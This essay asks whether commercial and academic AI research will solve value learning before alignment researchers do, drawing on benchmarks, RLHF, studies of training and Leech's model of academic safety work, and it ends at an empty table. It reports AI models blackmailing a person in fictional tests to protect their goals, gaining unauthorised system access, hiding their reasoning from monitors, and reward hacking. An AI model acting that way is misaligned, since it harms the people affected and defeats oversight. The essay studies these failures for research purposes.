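# Will commercial and academic AI research solve value learning before alignment researchers do, and do fast timelines change the answer?

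## The argument that others will solve value learning anyway

Value learning is AI research on getting a system to infer what people want or value and to act on it. Programmers can write down exactly what counts as winning a game of chess, but nobody can do that for a helpful answer, so a system has to learn that standard from people. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to keep advanced AI doing what people intend, treat this as a central problem because a very capable system that has learned the wrong standard could do great harm. Companies that sell AI assistants and university departments also work on it, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Some alignment researchers therefore think they should leave it alone, because their own work adds little if others are going to solve the problem anyway.

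### Booking a trip

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI assistants, opens with a user who asks an assistant to book a flight to New York but forgets to mention the dates. She might accept a layover but not a higher price. No available flight fits her budget, and she will realise that she needs checked luggage only when the assistant shows her a fare that includes it. Because following her instruction literally would not work, the assistant has to ask for the dates, find out where she would compromise, negotiate a new budget, and bring up the facts that lead her to form a wish she did not have at the start. The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, satisfied all of a simulated user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models had the most trouble with wishes that were impossible to satisfy and wishes that users formed during the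 conversation.

Newer models do well on an easier measure. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 recent models on how well they met the needs that simulated users voiced during a conversation, and scores in travel planning ranged from about 83 to 94 out of 100. The score excludes wishes that users never voiced. Models can also fail to meet needs that users do voice. Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car although the user had asked to keep the choice provisional, so it received full marks for the task but none for meeting the user's needs.

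Most requests also leave room for several acceptable answers, and the model's own preferences then determine which one the user gets. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms they picked ranged from $247 a night for one model to $393 for another. A traveller who doesn't say how she weighs price against quality gets the model's weighting, probably without noticing.

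### Preference learning, reward models and RLHF

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people prefer from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Imagine that the traveller has chosen between two hotels many times over. A simple model assumes that her chance of picking hotel A over hotel B depends on how the two differ:

chance of A = σ( a × (price of A − price of B) + b × (review score of A − review score of B) )

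Here σ is a function that turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. The statistician finds the weights a and b that best fit the traveller's record of choices. The ratio of b to a gives the extra dollars the traveller would pay for a better review score. Economists have long fitted such models to human buyers. Kireyev fitted a closely related model to the choices of AI models, and found that one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth about $107 a night to GPT-5.4 and $1,071 to the much smaller Phi-4 Mini. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) applies preference learning to the traveller. Its system infers what she likes from her past behaviour so that it can plan the trip without questioning her.

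Answers in ordinary language don't come with a number to score them by, so developers train a neural network to score them. This network, called a reward model, scores an AI system's outputs and supplies the signal for further training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system against a reward model fitted to human judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. People compare its answers and mark which they prefer. The developers then train the reward model, usually a copy of the first model, on those comparisons until it gives the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, the first model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers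 more likely.

That last step usually includes a brake. The training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where a larger β holds the system closer to how it behaved before. It needs the brake because the reward model is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". If training pushes hard enough on the score, the system can find answers that raters' past judgements happen to favour and that nobody wants. Scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to measure goes by the name of reward hacking.

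All of this is narrow value learning, which means learning what someone wants in a particular task or setting. Ambitious value learning would mean learning human values well enough that a very capable system could safely optimise for them. People in the dispute often don't specify which they mean, and academic usage differs again. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "value learning" for working out, from human examples and interactions, how well a decision accords with people's values, and adds that implementations remain scarce. They are not scarce if RLHF counts as value learning, but on the stricter definition mainstream research has barely started.

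### Sorting research by its purpose

The argument compares mainstream research with alignment-focused work. Mainstream research here means commercial or academic AI research done for reasons other than reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Alignment-focused work is research meant to keep advanced AI doing what people intend, regardless of who employs the researchers.

Sorting research by employer, with companies and universities on one side and alignment non-profits on the other, would misclassify much of it, because companies and universities also do safety research. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the major American academic institutions in its sample. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024)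 reviewed the same three companies' technical papers and selected work by its aim, looking for research on making AI unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on how much safety work outsiders do, offers a guess that perhaps a third of deliberate safety research takes place at universities, and leaves that share out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice.

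The purpose of research is harder to observe than who pays for it, though, and AI companies mix purposes. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* seeks someone to work on how people can supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and also to build monitoring for products already in use. It lists preference optimization among the useful kinds of experience and asks for people who "see safety and usefulness as coupled goals". In mid-2026 the company put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, so its organisation chart no longer shows which work is for safety and which is for products. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company's research chief wanted safety work to shape models earlier and more directly, while critics thought that a team inside research would have less power to delay a product.

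A reasonable test for mixed cases is whether the project would have gone ahead in much the same form if nobody involved had worried about catastrophic risk. Fitting a reward model so that customers find a chatbot more pleasant is mainstream research, even if an alignment team does it. An experiment on whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do is alignment-focused if concern about catastrophic risk prompted it, even if a product team later uses the result. Some projects will remain in dispute, but without some such rule the argument could be circular, because the "others" expected to solve value learning could turn out to be alignment researchers who work at companies.

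### The argument and the evidence it needs

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Mainstream researchers have reasons of their own to work on value learning.
2. What they produce is what safety needs.
3. They will produce it in time, before anyone builds systems that would be dangerous without it.
4. So extra alignment-focused work on value learning has low marginal value.

Marginal value is the difference that one more unit of work makes, given all the work that others will do. It can be low even when the problem is enormously important.

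Premise 1 is a claim about incentives, and the evidence for it is what companies sell, fund and publish. For example, *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a project of the business-software company Salesforce and the University of Illinois, tests models on simulated travellers who hint at what they want. One who prefers direct flights might say only that she keeps a tight schedule. The models of the time gave answers that fitted all of a user's wishes about 20% of the time, and the researchers also offered the test for training better models. An assistant that books the wrong flight is a bad product, so this work is worth doing even for people who have no theory of catastrophe. I would call premise 1 close to settled for narrow value learning, but this kind of evidence cannot show how far the incentive reaches.

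Premise 1 looks close to settled for narrow value learning, but a commercial test of this kind cannot show how far the incentive extends beyond narrow tasks.

Premise 2 needs technical evidence, not sales figures, because it depends on whether methods that work on today's tasks will still work on a system far more capable than the people judging it. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* said the main point of disagreement was that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. The more hopeful view in the essay is that at least some work on current systems will carry over. Experiments on current systems can only partly decide between these views. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made the same point about alignment generally in early 2026.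 He told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman.

Premise 3 compares two dates, so assessing it requires evidence of how long useful methods took to develop, as well as forecasts of AI progress. Timelines are how long until AI reaches a given level, such as automating AI research, and they determine how many years mainstream researchers have to solve value learning. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A faster takeoff leaves people less time to correct problems that arise during it.

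The conclusion needs all three premises to be true, which is less likely than it looks. Someone who gives premise 1 an 80% chance, premise 2 an 80% chance if premise 1 holds, and premise 3 an 80% chance if both hold should give all three together only about a 51% chance.

### Gleave's version, and a recent one

AI Impacts' August 2019 *Conversation with Adam Gleave* contains an early statement of the argument. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the course and effects of AI, and Gleave was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He said that many commercially valuable applications would require solving some of the safety problems, and added, "You've already seen this with value learning." He meant that researchers had begun to run into the limits of what they could write a reward function for, and were turning to imitation learning, in which a system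 copies human behaviour. He was wary of the phrase "value learning" because imitation might work as well. He also thought that people who had never heard of AI safety were doing the vast majority of the research relevant to it.

Gleave's observation supports premise 1 directly, but his support for premise 2 is a forecast. He granted that people were solving "much narrower versions" of what the safety community cared about, and expected them to take on broader ones as AI progressed. That expectation relied on progress being gradual, as did the optimism of the other researchers discussed in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020). He also didn't fully accept the conclusion. He doubted that the research community would solve every safety problem as far ahead of time as he would like, and he thought a few people working on safety could have great leverage, especially if they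 got other AI researchers to pay attention.

More recently, Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further. He had worked at the alignment organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, and he left his safety job in December 2025 because, he told Transformer, he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argued that language models pick up an understanding of human values from the human text they train on, and that developers can fail many times and learn from it. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* says that "intent-alignment is basically happening", where intent alignment means that a system tries to do what its user intends. He reaches something like step 4 by a different argument. His evidence comes from alignment research on language models, so he could be right that current methods suffice even if mainstream research alone would never have produced them.

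### What a researcher or funder has to decide

People who consider working on value learning, or funding it, usually compare it with other problems. A researcher with five years could improve preference models or study how to supervise systems whose work people cannot check, and a funder with money for one position faces the same choice. Both usually look at neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem gets, or will get, relative to its importance, because the first few people on a problem tend to find the most useful things to do.

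The number of people now working on AI safety is a poor guide to whether others will solve value learning. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2017 estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe, and objects that such figures leave out academics in neighbouring fields. A commenter replied that the same objection could be made for almost any cause, yet nobody thinks animal welfare is well covered because thousands of biologists study animals. The essay still judged AI safety highly neglected relative to its importance. The commenter did expect others to do much of the work, but in the future, which a count of present researchers can't measure.

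So the funder has to assess the particular piece of value learning she would pay for. If all three premises hold for it, her money buys a result that some company would have paid for a little later. If premise 2 fails, companies will build good AI travel agents but won't do the part that safety needs, and a funder who trusted the argument will have moved her money away from work no one else was going to do.

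## Which parts of value learning safety depends on

Companies could solve one part of value learning completely and leave another untouched, so we have to test the second premise, that mainstream research produces what safety needs, separately for each part. It helps to ask whether a paying customer would notice if the system got that part wrong. Companies fix what customers complain about, so failures that customers notice will eventually attract mainstream research. A regulator or a worried engineer might prompt research on the failures customers don't notice, but nobody can count on sales to do so.

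### One task, or everything a person wants

In his Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, who directs the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), put narrow and ambitious value learning at opposite ends of a spectrum. A system at the narrow end might learn that someone is trying to schedule an appointment. A system at the ambitious end would have learned her long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. It might spend months or years on things she would never have thought of doing, because it judged that they served what she really wanted.

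The travel assistant is at the narrow end, where customers notice most failures, because the traveller knows roughly what she asked for and finds out within days whether she got it. Christiano liked this kind of work partly because people already cared about its commercial applications. He also thought that if researchers tried to make AI serve its users' goals in every domain where AI was effective, a failure in any of them would show that control was lagging behind capability.

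He thought the approach could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions spread far beyond any simple domain. An owner who let an AI system run her company would see whether profits rose, but would find it much harder to tell whether the system had understood what she wanted the company to become.

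### The same choices can fit different values

Christiano made the ambitious problem as easy as he could to show where the difficulty lies. In his "easy goal inference problem", researchers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He considered this wide open. The table would make predicting the person trivial, but a system meant to do better than she does also has to work out which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

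Suppose the traveller can buy a $300 ticket with a $60 baggage fee or a $340 ticket with no fee. She buys the first and pays $360. She always picks the lower ticket price, regardless of fees. When asked, she says she wants the cheapest trip overall. At least three explanations of her behaviour fit these facts.

| What she wants | Where she goes wrong | What she books | What a good assistant would book |
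| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lowest total cost | She overlooks fees when booking | $300 ticket | $340 ticket |
| The lowest ticket price | She describes herself wrongly when asked | $300 ticket | $300 ticket |
| The highest ticket price | She always picks what she wants least, and describes herself wrongly too | $300 ticket | $340 ticket |

On the first account, her answer is sincere and her bookings are mistakes. On the second, she enjoys getting a cheap ticket, doesn't much mind the fees, and says what she thinks a sensible person would say. The third is absurd but fits just as well. More data of the same kind won't show which is right. If the assistant points out the fee and she switches to the $340 ticket, she has corrected a mistake on the first account, but on the second the assistant has nagged her out of something she liked.

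Standard methods settle the question by assumption. The formula for the traveller's hotel choices treats any choice of the worse option as a random mistake, which is more likely when the options are close in value. If a statistician fits the same formula to the traveller's flight choices, with one term for ticket prices and another for fees, the weight on fees will be near zero, which amounts to the second account. Christiano wrote that existing models of human error were mostly of this simple kind. Better prediction would not help either, because a perfect predictor would buy the $300 ticket just as the traveller does, getting "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

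Most people who look at the table will quickly pick the first account, because they know how airlines display prices and how easily buyers miss a fee. A language model trained on human text has learned much of this and can use it to guess what counts as a mistake. This was barely possible when Christiano wrote, and it weakens his argument in everyday cases. It helps less where people disagree about what the mistake is. If a founder works every weekend, her friends may disagree about whether she is ruining her life or living it as she wants, and a model trained on their opinions will reflect that disagreement.

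Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match experts. He was interested in what would still be missing, which customers are badly placed to ask for. An assistant that copies a traveller's mistakes gives her the booking she would have made herself, and she may be happy with it. A competitor could win her over by showing total prices, so the market may correct this error. It is less likely to correct a city planner's poor grasp of what residents want, because nobody sees the city that a better planner would have built.

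Safety may not require solving ambitious value learning, at least at first. *What is narrow value learning?*, a post in the same series on the AI Alignment Forum, offers narrow value learning as an alternative that doesn't rely on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Christiano allowed that someone might find a way to build up from simple domains. A reader of his post suggested that a system unsure of a person's preferences could instead protect her ability to act for herself. If developers can build systems that stay within these limits and hand large decisions back to people, ambitious value learning can wait. It becomes urgent if people give those decisions to AI systems anyway, and commercial pressure could well push them to.

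### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A system can work out correctly what someone wants and then do something else. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made working out what someone wants much easier than some prominent alignment researchers had expected. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment.

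Barnett's argument concerned what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from worthless or terrible ones. Barnett's standard was that the function should judge outcomes as well as an ordinary person does. MIRI's writers had illustrated the difficulty with stories. In one by Yudkowsky, you ask a genie to get your mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, by contrast, gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean.

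Barnett thought it important that anyone could ask GPT-4 to judge an outcome and read its answer. A system that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, and developers could not then use it to evaluate outcomes. They could ask a later model of the same kind as GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad, and get a judgement about as reliable as a person's. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values.

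The MIRI researchers replied that caring had always been the hard part. Soares, in a passage that Barnett quotes, said that of course an AI would be able to read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what it needed to know about value, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Years earlier, Bensinger had written an essay about a genie that knows but doesn't care, in which a superintelligence comes to understand its programmers' intentions fully but still pursues the flawed goal they first gave it. Bensinger did concede that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 did so early. Yudkowsky has since said his story was about how much information it takes to specify human values.

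There is good reason to expect that making an AI system care about human values will be harder than making it understand them. False beliefs about people make a system predict them badly, so training on human data will correct those beliefs. The same training gives the system no push towards better goals, because it can predict people perfectly with the wrong ones. MIRI's technical agenda illustrated this with evolution, noting that people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still see no reason to give up contraceptives.

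Barnett seems right about the history, since the passages he collected show MIRI's researchers worrying about both halves of the problem. His more useful finding for the second premise is that companies training language models for general use have largely solved the first half for ordinary cases. They would have had to solve it anyway, because customers would notice within minutes if an assistant took every request literally.

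When Barnett restated his argument a year later, he put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, unlike the machine in the old picture, which follows a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. Events in 2026 fit this less well. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the first three cases a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The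 second problem resembles that of Mickey's broom, which flooded the room by following its instructions, although these models could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

Customers notice when a system openly acts against their wishes. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes how penalising bad behaviour in training may produce a system that still seeks reward but is more careful to avoid getting caught. To customers, that system looks the same as one that shares their aims until it has a chance to do something that nobody can detect or reverse.

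### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Customers' complaints cover situations that have already come up, but safety also depends on behaviour in situations no customer has met. The best-documented test of this comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix a failure in the Claude 4 models, which had sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model reads a company's email and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often wrote out their reasons first. One noted that using personal information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called the matter an ethical grey area, and went ahead because its instructions gave it a goal to protect. The model recognised the relevant moral consideration and overrode it, as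 one would expect from the MIRI researchers' distinction.

Kutasov and colleagues traced the failure mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using software tools on its own. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with models. When the models began to act as agents, standard RLHF did not carry over well, and they fell back on what they had absorbed from the text they were first trained on, including science fiction about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

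The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. They measured its average rate of misbehavior across three kinds of dilemma that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
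| The same kind of dilemma, with replies that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first set of examples helped only a little, even though every example showed an AI refusing the kind of bait used in the test, which suggests that copying good conduct is not enough. Replies that explained the refusal in terms of ethics and values helped much more. The advice set did as well as the largest set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in those conversations faced no temptation itself and only helped a person think through one. It also did best of all the sets on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers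 skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values.

The researchers also tried selecting training examples with a commercial tool, the reward model that Anthropic was using for RLHF. This worked even less well than the simple set of refusals. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in such a setting.

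Training on cases close to a test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that wanted only to avoid bad publicity could have stopped at Sonnet 4.5. The researchers got better results with broader training material. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's intended values, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

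So values can carry over, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes alignment will be easy. But the experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it. The team members were also alignment researchers working on an alignment problem, so their success is evidence that deliberate work can solve the problem, but little evidence about whether product development alone would have solved it.

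Other experiments help explain why examples of good conduct are not enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how they were meant to behave before training them on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been given. Just as the traveller's bookings fitted several accounts of what she wanted, a set of good answers fits several accounts of why an assistant should give them. The examples alone do not determine which account governs the model's behaviour in a new situation.

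Ordinary testing may not reveal which one it is. Owain Evans has studied how narrow training on bad examples can make models misbehave much more widely. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, he tried several repairs, such as mixing in good data or adding corrective training afterwards. The repaired models looked almost entirely aligned under ordinary tests, but they often misbehaved again when given a different kind of prompt.

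By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was still dissatisfied with alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had by then applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model since Opus 4.5. The two assessments are compatible, because in *Teaching Claude Why* Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after much trial and error, while Lindsey was describing how such training usually goes. Lindsey's assessment is probably more relevant to whether standard methods will suffice, since a company under time pressure will often get the usual result.

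A sceptic who commented on *Returning to ARC* went further, saying that, as far as he could tell, the recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, despite large differences in how much those companies invested in alignment. If he is right, the extra alignment work has so far made little difference to this kind of failure, which counts against both the marginal value of that work and the adequacy of commercial training. But this is one person's impression, and he gave no figures.

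### Work that people cannot check

Everything so far assumes that someone can look at what a system did and judge whether it was good. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where this fails. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions that lead to a future that looks good on screen. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The model may contain the information that the footage is false, because it needs that information to predict the footage, but getting the model to report it is an unsolved problem.

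Preference learning does not help here, because its data are people's judgements of what they can see. If raters find the tampered picture as pleasing as the real one, a reward model fitted to their ratings will score the two alike. If they find the tampered picture slightly more pleasing, training will favour tampering. With more raters, we would only measure the same mistaken judgement more precisely.

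A more ordinary case is a firm that asks an AI system to make its software secure. The system reports that it has fixed every vulnerability, but the firm's engineers don't understand the code well enough to tell whether the work was thorough until somebody breaks in. Customers eventually notice such failures, and a few expensive break-ins would create a market for better checking. That process only works for harms that people can survive and learn from, so it would fail if the first visible sign of a problem were that people had lost control of the system.

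Meanwhile, AI agents are increasingly able to do research on failures that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten, and worked on tests the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because public benchmarks already existed for them, so they could use test scores to check whether a fix had worked. They distinguished these problems from ones such as eliciting latent knowledge, where a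 flawed human judge may miss an error. A funder should therefore expect more of the measurable work to get done without her funding.

When the results of a model's work are hard to judge, people can check the work by reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team has moved towards methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

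How much this matters depends on when human judgement stops being reliable. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He expects methods that rely on monitoring to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and he says nobody knows when that will be. That leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods could work in principle, though he adds that an AI takeover might still happen because developers had applied them badly. Many of those methods came from alignment researchers, so the 70–80% figure is not an estimate of how far mainstream research would get alone.

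### Many people, and what they would want on reflection

Most of the methods described so far treat "the user" or "the human" as one person. RLHF pools the judgements of many, and the pooling itself settles some disagreements. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A standard reward model will give short answers a score higher by *d*, where σ(*d*) = 0.6, so *d* is about 0.4. Training against that score, with the usual brake β, has a known best solution:

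odds of a short answer after training = odds before × e^(*d*/β)

If the system began by giving each kind of answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds favor a short answer by about 58 to 1. Everyone then gets short answers about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the raters preferred them.

The other 40% of customers would notice this, and a company can keep them by learning each user's taste separately. This doesn't work when everyone has to live with the same decision. Suppose three neighbours are choosing between a park, a clinic and flats for an empty plot. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers the clinic, then flats, then the park, and the third prefers flats, then the park, then the clinic. Two prefer the park to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to flats, and two prefer flats to the park. No set of scores for the options can match all three majorities, so a system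 that learned every neighbour's wishes perfectly would still need a rule for combining them, and the neighbours might disagree about the rule.

AI systems often affect people who are not customers. A landlord who uses an AI system to set rents will notice if it misreads what he wants, but he has little reason to complain if it ignores what his tenants want. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has called for more attention to settings with many people and many AI systems. Market pressure to represent people who don't pay is weak, so voters and courts would have to make up for it.

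People may also want different things after they have thought for longer. Yudkowsky uses the term coherent extrapolated volition for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Part of the dispute over Barnett's essay arose because he meant the values people express when asked, which GPT-4 can report fairly well, while some of his critics meant the values people would eventually reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that choosing between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. No experiment could confirm this at present. *What is narrow value learning?* points out that people haven't even developed the criteria they would use to judge situations nobody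 has yet faced.

Customers won't reject a product because it fails to predict what they would value after long reflection, and avoiding catastrophe probably doesn't require such predictions either. Yudkowsky has said that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he doesn't mean matching exact human values, and that getting a powerful system not to kill everyone would be hard enough. On that view, work on reflective values affects how good the future is if people keep control of their AI systems. A funder worried mainly about losing control has more reason to fund ways of checking AI work that people can't judge themselves.

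## How to estimate what one more alignment researcher adds

One more alignment researcher adds the difference between what the field will produce with her and what it would have produced without her. If she takes a post that someone almost as good would have filled, the difference is small. If the post is new, the difference depends on how many other people work on the problem and how her results combine with theirs.

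### Work that replaces hers and work that needs it

Collecting ratings to train a reward model has diminishing returns. Suppose a company wants to know what share of people prefer short answers, and the true share is about half. After 100 ratings, its estimate will typically be off by 5 percentage points. Another 100 ratings cut that to about 3.5 points. If the company already has 10,000 ratings, the typical error is half a point, and another 100 make almost no difference. Research often has diminishing returns too, because people try the easy and promising ideas first.

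Two pieces of work are substitutes when either would solve the problem. Suppose a reward model gives long answers high scores just for being long, and an alignment researcher and a company team both look for a fix. Whoever finishes second adds little. If the researcher finishes six months before the company, people can use the fix six months sooner, and the value of those months depends on how close anyone is to building dangerous systems.

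Two pieces of work are complements when each makes the other more useful. Suppose a new alignment researcher finds a way to help raters spot mistakes in code they don't fully understand. Better ratings help only if the reward model fits them closely and training then follows its scores. Companies have their own reasons to improve both steps, and each improvement makes her method more useful.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose mainstream research has probability *a* of succeeding at its part of a problem, alignment-focused work has probability *b* of succeeding at its part, and neither affects the other.

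If either part is enough: chance of success = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If success takes both parts: chance of success = *a* × *b*

Suppose mainstream progress raises *a* from 50% to 90%. If either part is enough for success, the value of alignment work falls by 80%, because an extra percentage point on *b* now adds a tenth of a point to the chance of success instead of half a point. If success takes both parts, that value rises by 80%, since the extra point now adds nine-tenths of a point. A funder who hears that companies are getting better at value learning therefore needs to know which case she is in before she can decide whether to leave the field.

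A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* drew the same distinction between alignment methods. Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, while amplification has a person answer hard questions with the help of AI assistants. The commenter thought either method could replace the other, so neglecting one would not matter much. But the commenter thought alignment and robustness (continuing to work under unusual or hostile conditions) are probably both necessary, so neglecting either would be serious. Gavin Leech, who wrote the essay, replied with a case closer to reward modelling. People might get much better at designing rewards without getting better at making sure a trained system adopts the goal those rewards describe, and he could imagine this doing harm.

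### Leech's model of academic safety work

Leech wrote the essay in 2020 as a PhD student, which he declared as a conflict of interest. He had decided to work on AI safety partly because of figures such as 80,000 Hours' 2019 estimate that the field received less than $50 million a year, and he wanted to measure the work not counted in those figures. His standard example is work on robustness. A system that random noise can reliably break is both less safe and less useful, so researchers with no interest in preventing catastrophe will try to fix it.

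His model estimates the share of academic AI research that is relevant to safety, which he calls SR:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

By long-term safety he meant controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. He tried to estimate the inputs in a spreadsheet but warned that none of them was obvious. The values below are purely illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
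| --- | --- | --- |
| C | Share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable | 0.9 |
| S | Share of AI research on short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems | 0.02 |
| CS | Share of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety | 0.1 |
| SL | Share of short-term safety research that also helps long-term safety | 0.1 |

The first term in the formula covers capabilities researchers. With these values, they make up 90% of the field and a tenth of their work also helps short-term safety, which gives 9%. The second term adds the 2% who work on short-term safety directly. A tenth of this combined 11% also helps long-term safety, so SR is 1.1%.

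Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If there were 90,000, an SR of 1.1% would give 990 relevant researchers. He then assumed that each unit of their work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI, a discount he considered very high. That leaves the equivalent of 198 explicit safety researchers. For comparison, a 2019 round-up of AI safety research, which Leech used as one measure of the explicit field, included about 110 AI researchers.

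If SL is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the 198 falls to about 20. The reason is clearer when the formula is rearranged:

SR = SL × (C × CS + S)

SL multiplies everything else, so doubling it would double the result. Doubling S would only raise the result from 198 to 234, and halving CS would lower it to 117. People also disagree about SL by much more than a factor of two. Someone who expects methods for controlling chatbots to carry over to AGI might put it at 0.3, while someone who thinks AGI will raise different problems would put it close to zero. Leech accepted that mainstream work would also have near-zero relevance on that second view.

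The discount matters just as much, because it also multiplies the whole estimate. Another commenter, Vojta, thought research might be only 10% less useful when the researcher doesn't know that catastrophic risk from AI might exist, but he wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. The next table applies Leech's 80% discount and Vojta's 98% to the illustrative field of 90,000.

| SL | Relevant researchers | Equivalent after an 80% discount | Equivalent after a 98% discount |
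| --- | --- | --- | --- |
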